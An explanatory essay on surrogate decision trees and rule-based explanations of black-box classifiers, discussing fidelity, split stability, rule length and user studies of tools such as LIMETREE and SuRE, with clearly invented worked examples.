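On ImageNet, 3.67 corresponds to a typical error of 0.19 in the probability, and 0.60 corresponds to a typical error of 0.08. The complete tree's zeros for pictures follow from the proof, so they confirm that the program works but are not evidence about the classifiers. The corrected trees had to be deeper than the ordinary ones to get a similar error, as expected from the invented example.

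Sokol and Flach conclude that their trees are more faithful than LIME at two thirds of its complexity. This comparison favours the trees because it compares a tree's depth with the number of weights in a linear model. With eight segments, a tree at 75 per cent of full depth can have up to 64 leaf values, while the linear model has eight weights and a constant. The errors are also for long rules, with six conditions per path at that depth, and a reader who wants two or three conditions should expect a larger error.

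The average error over many pictures may not reflect the error for the one being explained. The ordinary tree's error on ImageNet has a standard deviation of 0.61, slightly more than its mean of 0.60, so some photographs must have had much larger errors than others. Errors for different classes are also hard to compare. For the class ranked third, linear LIME's error on ImageNet was only 0.63, probably because the black box gives such a class a low probability for most masks, so there is little variation to predict.

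### Why the correction fails on tables

The corrected trees were far worse than linear LIME on both tables. They were also worse than always answering 0.5, which is never off by more than 0.5 and so has a squared error of at most 0.25, or 25 on the scale used here.

Sokol and Flach attribute the failure to the fact that different rows can have the same mask. The leaf gets the black box's probability for a single made-up row, whereas an average would smooth out the differences between rows with the same mask.

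Chance probably does not explain errors this large. If the made-up row were typical of the rows at its leaf, using its probability instead of their average would roughly double the expected squared error. For the wines, that would raise the complete tree's error from 0.7 to about 1.4. The 0.7 may be too low, because some leaves may contain very few rows, but 55.4 is still far above 1.4. A plausible explanation is that the made-up rows differ systematically from the others. Sokol and Flach generated the 10,000 rows close to the explained row, while a row rebuilt from a mask can lie anywhere in the chosen bins.

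The complete tree does not reach zero on tables either, because rows with different probabilities still share a mask. Fitting the tree to the original columns helps with both problems, but Sokol and Flach do not claim perfect fidelity for that method.

### The right probabilities from the wrong features

A surrogate can match the black box's outputs but explain them incorrectly. Suppose a lender's black box uses only income. In the sample, people with higher incomes also pay higher rents, and the surrogate tree splits on rent. Its rule "rent above 1,500 → approval 0.90" may fit the sample almost perfectly, but moving to a more expensive flat would not raise an applicant's approval score.

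Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 methods for explaining random forests, using 11 simulated settings and 67 real data sets. They measured how closely each method reproduced the forest's predictions and its use of variables. No method was best at everything. In the simulations with class labels, picking the most representative tree from the forest best reproduced the forest's use of variables, but other methods matched its predictions better. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that matching predictions is not enough to explain a forest.

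CART tends to favour columns with many different values, because they offer more possible cut points and so more chances to find one that reduces the error by luck. Other algorithms avoid this by choosing the column with a statistical test before looking for a cut point.

Masks remove much of this problem. Each feature has only one possible split. When the full set of masks is used with equal weights, each segment is visible in exactly half of the pictures, regardless of which other segments are visible, so one segment cannot substitute for another the way rent did for income. Large random samples of masks come close to this balance.

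For tables, the analyst can change a single feature and query the black box again. In the invented case, changing only the rent would leave the approval probability unchanged, showing that the rule does not match the classifier. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* includes a stricter test of this kind, in which a rule must still match the network after an intervention that preserves only the components the rule names. That test requires access to the network's internals. For pictures, an analyst without that access can imitate the test by covering every part the rule does not mention. The rule "ball covered AND head visible → 0.93" does not mention the coat, so the analyst covers the coat as well as the ball, and the black box then gives 0.90.

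### Splits that change with the sample

When the analyst queries only some of the masks, another sample can produce another tree. Suppose that in the invented example the sample happens to contain only the masks 110, 100, 001 and 000, with probabilities of 0.96, 0.90, 0.02 and 0.04. The head now separates high from low probabilities almost perfectly, so CART splits on it first and can stop there:

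**head visible → 0.93**

The tree's average squared error on the four sampled pictures is only 0.0005, but the rule does not mention the ball. The black box gives a confidence of 0.30 for the original photograph, in which the head is visible, and an average of 0.59 over all four masks with a visible head. The low error on the sample did not ensure that the rule would match the black box on other pictures, because no sampled picture contained both the head and the ball.

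Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, study how large a sample must be for the tree's splits to become stable. They build global surrogates by drawing artificial rows at random and using the black box's outputs for them. They prove that a split approaches the best possible one as the sample grows, assuming that there is a single best split, the rows are spread uniformly over the possible values, and the program searches greedily, as CART does.

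For a numeric feature between a and b, they find that the distance from the best cut point shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Their argument starts from the chance that none of n − 1 random values falls within a distance t of the best cut point, which is

(1 − 2t / (b − a))ⁿ⁻¹

If t is 3(b − a) / (2(n − 1)), this chance is about e⁻³, or 5 per cent, so they use that t as the margin of a 95 per cent confidence interval. With 500 random values of sugar content between 0 and 100 g, the margin is 0.3 g.

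Lu and Lee tested the interval on a function with a single sudden jump and found that it contained the true cut point about 95 per cent of the time for samples of 500 or more. A jump is an easy case because a cut in the wrong place mixes high and low outputs. If the probability rises gradually, neighbouring cut points are almost equally good, and the estimated cut point may vary more than the formula implies.

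They consider exact ties between splits rare and harmless, since either choice is reasonable. Ties are more likely with only a few masks and with labels instead of probabilities. In the example with invented labels, the head and the coat separated the labels equally well. Either split may be reasonable for prediction, but the choice changes the rule the reader gets.

An unstable split does the most damage near the root, because every later split depends on it. Lu and Lee therefore repeat the choice of split at each important node, typically 100 times with new rows. They record how often each feature is chosen and, for the most common one, how the cut points are distributed, and then use the most frequent choice. In a simulation with two features and nine such nodes, the same feature was chosen every time at eight nodes and 97 per cent of the time at the ninth. This was an easy test because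 there were only two features to choose from. Repeating the choice is slow, so they do it only for the upper part of the tree that people will read, and use an ordinary algorithm to grow the rest.

The splits that people read may account for only a small part of a tree's fidelity to the black box. Lu and Lee fitted trees to two black-box models that predicted house prices in Boston. The readable splits accounted for 74.5 per cent of the total reduction in error when the model was a random forest, but only 26.3 per cent when it was a support vector machine.

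Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measure stability by explaining the same input repeatedly with new samples. They turn each explanation into a list of feature weights and calculate the average cosine similarity between the lists, which is 1 when the weights always have the same proportions. They compare the explanations of neighbouring inputs in the same way. This score can miss important changes in rules, because two trees may give the ball the same importance but combine it with different conditions. Counting how often the same maximising rule recurs would be more direct. Neither method measures fidelity, since a surrogate can make the same mistake every time.

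Querying every mask of a deterministic black box removes the instability caused by sampling. The tree can then change only if the program breaks ties at random or the analyst changes the segments, the covering or the weights.

### Features that stay out of view

A short tree can omit a feature that matters a great deal. None of the four invented rules includes the coat, yet when the ball and the head are covered, the classifier's confidence is either 0.04 or 0.60, depending on whether the coat is covered too. CART reached its depth limit before it could split on the coat.

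Someone can use a limit on tree size to hide a feature. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, considered an imaginary bank that has to publish a small surrogate tree of its lending decisions. They proved, for a simple setting with independent features, that the bank could refuse every applicant from one group while the full tree split on group membership only at a level too deep to appear in the published version. The trees in their study imitate labels, but a size limit can also cut off a condition in a tree fitted to probabilities.

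The same thing can happen without intent to deceive, for instance when a lender has trained its classifier on poor data. Wilhelm and Zweig note that a simple comparison of approval rates reveals when a group is excluded entirely, whatever the tree looks like. Discrimination that affects only part of a group is harder to find. An auditor who suspects a particular feature can query pairs of applicants who differ only in that feature. This test does not depend on the surrogate.

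### What to report beside the average

*LIMETREE* recommends always telling people how faithful an explanation is, especially when much depends on it. For a single rule, the most useful additions to the average are the lowest and highest probabilities that the black box gave under the rule, and the number of queries behind them:

**ball covered AND head visible → 0.93 on average (0.90 to 0.96, both masks queried)**

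**ball covered AND head covered → 0.32 on average (0.04 to 0.60, both masks queried)**

The average can stand for each picture with the first range but not with the second, where the rule probably needs another condition. For a maximising rule, the lowest value matters most, because it shows how far the confidence can fall while all the conditions still hold.

A narrow range means little without the number of queries. The lowest and highest values for the Labrador rule with eight conditions are both 0.98, but only because the rule covers a single mask. When a rule covers too many masks to query them all, the true range may be wider than the observed one. If the analyst draws n masks at random under a fixed rule, the chance that one further random mask gets a lower probability than all of them is at most 1 / (n + 1), or one in three after two queries and one in a hundred after 99. The analyst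 has to draw new masks after choosing the rule, or selection bias will make both the range and the average look too favourable.

For tabular data, the report should also include the share of real data that satisfies the rule. In Lu and Lee's tree for the random forest, only 1.2 per cent of the real houses were on the path suggesting that large houses in poorer districts could cost less than smaller houses in richer ones. Two branches of the tree for the support vector machine contained no real houses. Their leaf values came entirely from artificial rows, so they described how the black box would price houses absent from the real data.

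## How readable the rule is and what shortening it costs

A rule with fewer conditions is quicker to read, but it covers more inputs, and the black box's outputs for those inputs may differ widely. The table shows this for the invented photograph of the dog with the ball, using the maximising rule for "retriever" from CART trees of increasing depth.

| Rule (invented example) | Average confidence | Masks covered | Lowest and highest confidence | Average squared error of the whole tree |
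|---|---|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 0.39 | 8 of 8 | 0.02 to 0.96 | 0.127 |
| ball covered | 0.625 | 4 of 8 | 0.04 to 0.96 | 0.072 |
| ball covered AND head visible | 0.93 | 2 of 8 | 0.90 to 0.96 | 0.021 |
| ball covered AND head visible AND coat visible | 0.96 | 1 of 8 | 0.96 | 0 |

Dropping the coat from the longest rule lowers the average confidence by only 0.03, and the lowest confidence is still 0.90. Dropping the head as well lowers the average by about 0.3. The rule then also includes the picture with everything covered, to which the black box gives a confidence of only 0.04.

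The one-condition rule, "ball covered", is worse than the tree's error suggests. Splitting on the ball cuts that error by more than 40 per cent, but the improvement comes from the other branch, where the ball is visible and every probability is 0.30 or lower. The confidences under "ball covered" have a standard deviation of 0.364, slightly more than the 0.357 for all eight pictures, so the improvement doesn't help someone who reads only the maximising rule.

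### Length, coverage and depth

With a complete set of masks, a rule's length determines its coverage, because each condition halves the number of masks. The confidence depends on which conditions the rule contains. Dropping one condition from the longest rule in the table gives three different rules:

- ball covered AND head visible → 0.93
- ball covered AND coat visible → 0.78
- head visible AND coat visible → 0.63

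Each of the three rules has two conditions and covers 25 per cent of the masks. A longer rule can also have a lower confidence than a shorter one. When the tree adds a test of the head, "ball covered → 0.625" becomes "ball covered AND head covered → 0.32".

In tabular data, a rule's length doesn't determine how many cases it covers. "Age over 40" and "age over 90" each have one condition, but the first may cover half of a lender's applicants and the second almost none.

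A tree's depth is the length of its longest path, and the other paths can be shorter. In the invented example, the analyst could leave the visible-ball branch unsplit and use the single rule "ball visible → 0.155". The tree would still have depth 2 and the same maximising rule, and its average squared error would rise only from 0.021 to 0.025.

A path can also contain more tests than the rule needs. *LIMETREE* points out that tests on the same column of a table can be merged, as PRIM's cuts are. For example, "sugar over 40", "sugar below 80" and "sugar over 60" become "sugar 60 to 80".

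### Shorter rules on real data

Real trees are much larger than the invented one. Di Castro and Bertini (2019), in *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, fitted trees to the labels of several black boxes and recorded how fidelity changed with tree size. The table gives their results for a neural network and a credit-risk data set. The rule counts are derived from their node counts, since every internal node has two branches.

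| Maximum depth | Nodes | Rules | Fidelity to the network's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 101 | 51 | 94.2% |
| 8 | 203 | 102 | 97.7% |
| 10 | 291 | 146 | 99.3% |
| 12 | 319 | 160 | 99.9% |
| 14 | 325 | 163 | 100.0% |

Di Castro and Bertini conclude that users can often accept a small loss of fidelity for a much simpler tree. The smallest tree here matches 94.2 per cent of the labels with fewer than a third of the rules. But it still has 51 rules with up to six conditions each, and a rule can be poor even when the overall score is high. The perfect score at depth 14 may also result from overfitting.

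Another way to get short rules is to take them from many trees. In a single tree, every rule begins with the root's test, even if that test matters little for the inputs further down. Yuan, Barr and colleagues avoided this in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) by fitting a random forest, with 100 trees by default, to the black box's labels. Their program goes down each tree until it finds a node that meets the user's limits on length, coverage and fidelity, and turns the path to that node into a rule. It then builds a small set by repeatedly adding the rule that covers the most inputs not yet covered, and stops when another rule would add less than 0.5 per cent to the coverage.

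Yuan and colleagues compared the forest's rules with those of a single surrogate tree on ten data sets. Each rule had to cover at least five inputs and match the black box's label on at least 85 per cent of them. On most two-class data sets, the forest's rules covered all or nearly all of the inputs with at most two conditions each. The single tree needed much longer rules to cover as many. The forest produced more rules, but about 15 were enough on nine of the ten data sets.

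The short rules became less useful as the researchers required more fidelity. In one test, coverage fell markedly on every data set as the requirement approached 90 per cent. Rules from different trees can also overlap, so an input may satisfy two rules that predict different classes.

A minimum of five inputs can also let in rules whose fidelity is due to chance. With five inputs and a threshold of 85 per cent, all five labels must match, because four out of five is only 80 per cent. If a black box gives one class to 70 per cent of all inputs, five inputs picked at random will all get that class about 17 per cent of the time. There are many chances for this to happen in a forest of 100 trees.

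A rule with few conditions can still be hard to read if its thresholds are unfamiliar. Yuan and colleagues give the example "skin thickness below 31", which means little to a reader who doesn't know whether 31 is high. By default, their program therefore divides each numeric column into three bins, which a display can label "low", "medium" and "high". These labels are easier to understand, but the bins have the same weakness as LIME's quartile bins, whose boundaries don't depend on the black box's output.

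### What people did with trees and rules

The pilot study for *LIMETREE* had eight participants, six with a background in machine learning. Their photograph had one segment for each of three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a ball. The study used the black box's two most relevant classes for each object, for example "golden retriever" and "Labrador retriever" for the dog. Participants received six linear LIME explanations, one per class, and a single tree of depth three that covered all six classes. The order was random, and the researchers did not name the methods.

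The participants answered six questions with each method. In one, they chose whether the presence of the cat decreased, increased or did not change the model's confidence that there was a dog. They had answered similar questions by intuition before they saw any explanation. Those answers overlapped very little with the later ones, which suggests that people used the explanations.

Participants answered 25 per cent more questions correctly with the tree than with LIME. Yet all eight rated extracting explanations from the tree as difficult or very difficult, and LIME as easy or very easy. Sokol and Flach suspect that people misread the linear explanations and were too confident about them. Another possible reason is that a linear model gives each object a single weight, which hides how the objects interact.

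The size of the improvement is uncertain. Eight people answering six questions gave 48 answers per method, and the paper does not report how many were correct. If 24 were correct with LIME, the tree led to 30 or 36 correct answers, depending on whether the 25 per cent improvement is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points.

The pilot also provides little evidence about how readable a single rule is, because *LIMETREE* showed the participants a drawing of the whole tree. A tree of depth three can have eight leaves, and with six classes that makes 48 probabilities. To find the effect of the cat on one dog class, a reader may have to compare four pairs of leaves. Sokol and Flach expect a program to do this work in future and show people only the result.

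The paper's discussion of overconfidence cites work by Xuan and colleagues (2025) on people who read too much into what an explanation leaves unspecified. A short rule could easily cause this mistake. "Ball covered → 0.625" does not mention the head, so a reader may conclude that the head doesn't matter, although the average is 0.93 with the head visible and only 0.32 with it covered.

Yuan and colleagues watched seven data specialists from a banking company use rules to study a classifier of loan applications. Each session lasted 90 to 120 minutes, and the participants said aloud what they wanted to find out. The program could show rules of any length and displayed some with more than two conditions, but the specialists almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at a time. Most often they looked at the effect of a single feature.

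This is the most direct evidence here for keeping rules to one or two conditions, but it comes from seven people at one company with one set of tools. It shows only what they chose to do. Asking people to predict the black box's output from rules of different lengths would better test what they can understand.

Earlier researchers studied the layout of rules as well as their length. In Yuan and colleagues' summary, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that people did better with decision tables than with trees or lists. But another experiment found structured text better than trees and tables for finding the conditions that lead to an action, and a third found trees better for following investment strategies. The best layout seems to depend on the task. Lage and colleagues (2019) separated the complexity of an explanation into its size, the number of concepts a reader must hold in mind, and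 the number of repeated terms. Two rules with the same number of conditions can differ in how many concepts they involve and how many terms they repeat.

### Rules shown as pictures or text

*LIMETREE* claims that rules about images and text are comprehensible at any length. A rule can't have more conditions than the input has segments or words, and a program can show it as an image with some segments covered or a text with some words deleted. The rule for the Labrador behind the tennis ball has eight conditions. Readers who don't know how the segments are numbered can't interpret it as x₁=0 AND x₂=0 and so on, but the program can show them a picture of the dog's face and part of its body, with black patches over the ball and the surrounding area.

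The picture is clearer than the written rule when segments have no obvious names, because a reader can see where the black patch is but would need an explanation of "Segment 1 covered". The reader also sees the whole combination at once instead of working through eight conditions.

This display works best for the longest rules. A rule that fixes all eight segments describes exactly one picture, so the program can draw that picture and print the black box's probability under it. A rule with two conditions leaves six segments open and describes 64 pictures. Showing only one of them would suggest that the rule also fixes the other six segments. In a drawing of a short tree, *LIMETREE* shades the open segments blue to show that they may be visible or covered. The reader then has to understand a third state, and the black box has not scored the shaded picture.

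For short rules, an analyst could show actual pictures. The rule "ball covered AND head visible → 0.93" needs only two, one with the coat visible (0.96) and one with it covered (0.90). For a rule that covers 64 pictures, the two with the lowest and highest probabilities would show how much the confidence varies. *LIMETREE* similarly shows examples from the same leaf, a kind of explanation it calls an exemplar. Exemplars make a rule concrete, but a reader has to guess which of their shared properties the rule requires.

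A partly covered picture is also useful only if people can recognise what remains, and participants in Carter and colleagues' experiment rarely could. Large segments should be easier to recognise than the scattered pixels they saw, but a program could still select a few patches of background that mean nothing to a reader.

Text has its own difficulties. The limit on length offers little help with a review of 200 words, since a rule about it could have up to 200 conditions. Deleting words also leaves no trace. Suppose a classifier of hotel reviews reads "the room was not clean", and a surrogate tree gives this rule (the rule and its number are invented):

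**"not" deleted AND "clean" kept → "positive" 0.90**

A program could display the rule as "the room was clean". That is easy to read, but the reader can't see that the original contained "not", or that the rule leaves "the", "room" and "was" open. Crossing out "not", printing "clean" in bold and leaving the other words in grey would show which word the rule excludes, which it requires and which it leaves open. In a long text with many crossed-out words, however, this display would lose much of the shortened text's simplicity.

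### Switching conditions on and off

Sokol and Flach acknowledge in *LIMETREE* that people find it hard to tell from a rule how each condition affects the prediction. Drawing the Labrador rule as a picture does not solve this, because even a clear picture does not show why the probability is high.

The earlier version of *LIMETREE* proposes an interactive display to deal with this. The user would cover or uncover a segment by clicking on it, or add or remove words in a text, and watch the prediction change. The paper leaves the interface for later work, so there is no test of whether it helps.

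The invented example starts from the picture with the highest probability of "retriever", in which only the ball is covered.

| Click (invented example) | New probability | Change from 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| uncover the ball | 0.30 | −0.66 |
| cover the head | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| cover the coat | 0.90 | −0.06 |

Three clicks are enough to show that the ball matters most for this picture and the coat hardly matters, so the coat condition is the first to drop if the rule has to be shorter.

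These changes add up to 1.08, more than the 0.96 available, so they are not fixed shares of the probability. They also depend on the starting picture. If the coat is already covered, covering the head lowers the probability by 0.86 instead of 0.36. Single clicks can miss an effect entirely. If two neighbouring segments both show part of the ball, the black box may recognise it from either one, and covering only one would change little. With eight segments there are 28 pairs to try, so a program would have to suggest the informative ones.

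It also matters whether the black box or the surrogate tree supplies the new probability. *LIMETREE* allows either for such "what if" questions, depending on how many resources it takes to query the black box. In the invented tree of depth 2, no path tests the coat, so clicking on the coat would never change the tree's probability, and the user would learn something false about the classifier. A complete tree avoids this problem for images and text, and so does querying the black box directly.

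### Displays for tables

Sokol and Flach are less hopeful about tabular data. They argue in *LIMETREE* that long rules about it have no equivalent of the covered picture, because people can see only three dimensions, or four if the display changes over time. That is a good argument against plotting the data as points in space, but a display can also give each feature its own column.

The tool by Di Castro and Bertini shows the rules in a panel with one row for each leaf and one column for each feature. It draws each condition as a bar that covers the permitted range. A reader can look along a row to read one rule, or down a column to see how all the rules use a feature. Each row also shows how many inputs satisfy the rule, how they divide among the classes and how often the rule matches the black box.

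The same tool lets users see how much fidelity is lost by shortening the tree. Clicking on a node removes everything below it, and two bars show the remaining fidelity and the remaining share of the tree. Users can instead pick a fidelity with a slider, and the program cuts the tree to match. Both controls use the fidelity of the whole tree, which can hide a poor rule, but the panel also shows the fidelity of each rule.

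Five people with extensive experience in machine learning tried the tool. All five correctly answered practice questions about reading the rules, which used a simple data set about iris flowers. Two then spent almost an hour on the credit data and described many relationships between the features and the predictions. Di Castro and Bertini did not compare the panel with a plain list of rules, but they plan to do so later. They also say the display needs to handle more features.

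SuRE, the tool by Yuan and colleagues, combines the columns with a tree. Each row is a level of the tree, and nodes that test the same feature are in the same column. Each node is a square whose size shows its coverage and whose colours show the mix of classes. Shading marks the inputs the black box got wrong. Pointing at a node highlights its path and displays the rule in words.

Yuan and colleagues tested the display on 24 students with experience of machine learning. After some training, the students answered ten scored questions, such as which rule a node represented or which node covered the fewest loan applications. Between 22 and 24 students answered each question correctly. Most found the tasks easy, but 87.5 per cent strongly agreed that the questions about reading nodes were easy, compared with only 37.5 per cent for those that required searching. The questions tested whether people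 could extract information from the drawing, not whether they could predict the black box's output or notice when a rule was misleading.

SuRE can also show the rules as a plain list or as an indented list that groups rules with the same first condition. The seven specialists kept switching between the three displays, although the researchers had expected each person to settle on one. They used the plain list to check the exact rules and the indented list to start from an important condition. They used the tree for the widest range of tasks, such as tracking how the mix of classes changed as a rule got longer.

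They also wanted to change the rules. Six of the 53 questions that Yuan and colleagues classified were about moving a threshold, for instance to see whether the prediction would change. SuRE could not do this because it showed only the rules its algorithm had found. Someone who can query the black box can answer such a question directly by changing only that value in an application.
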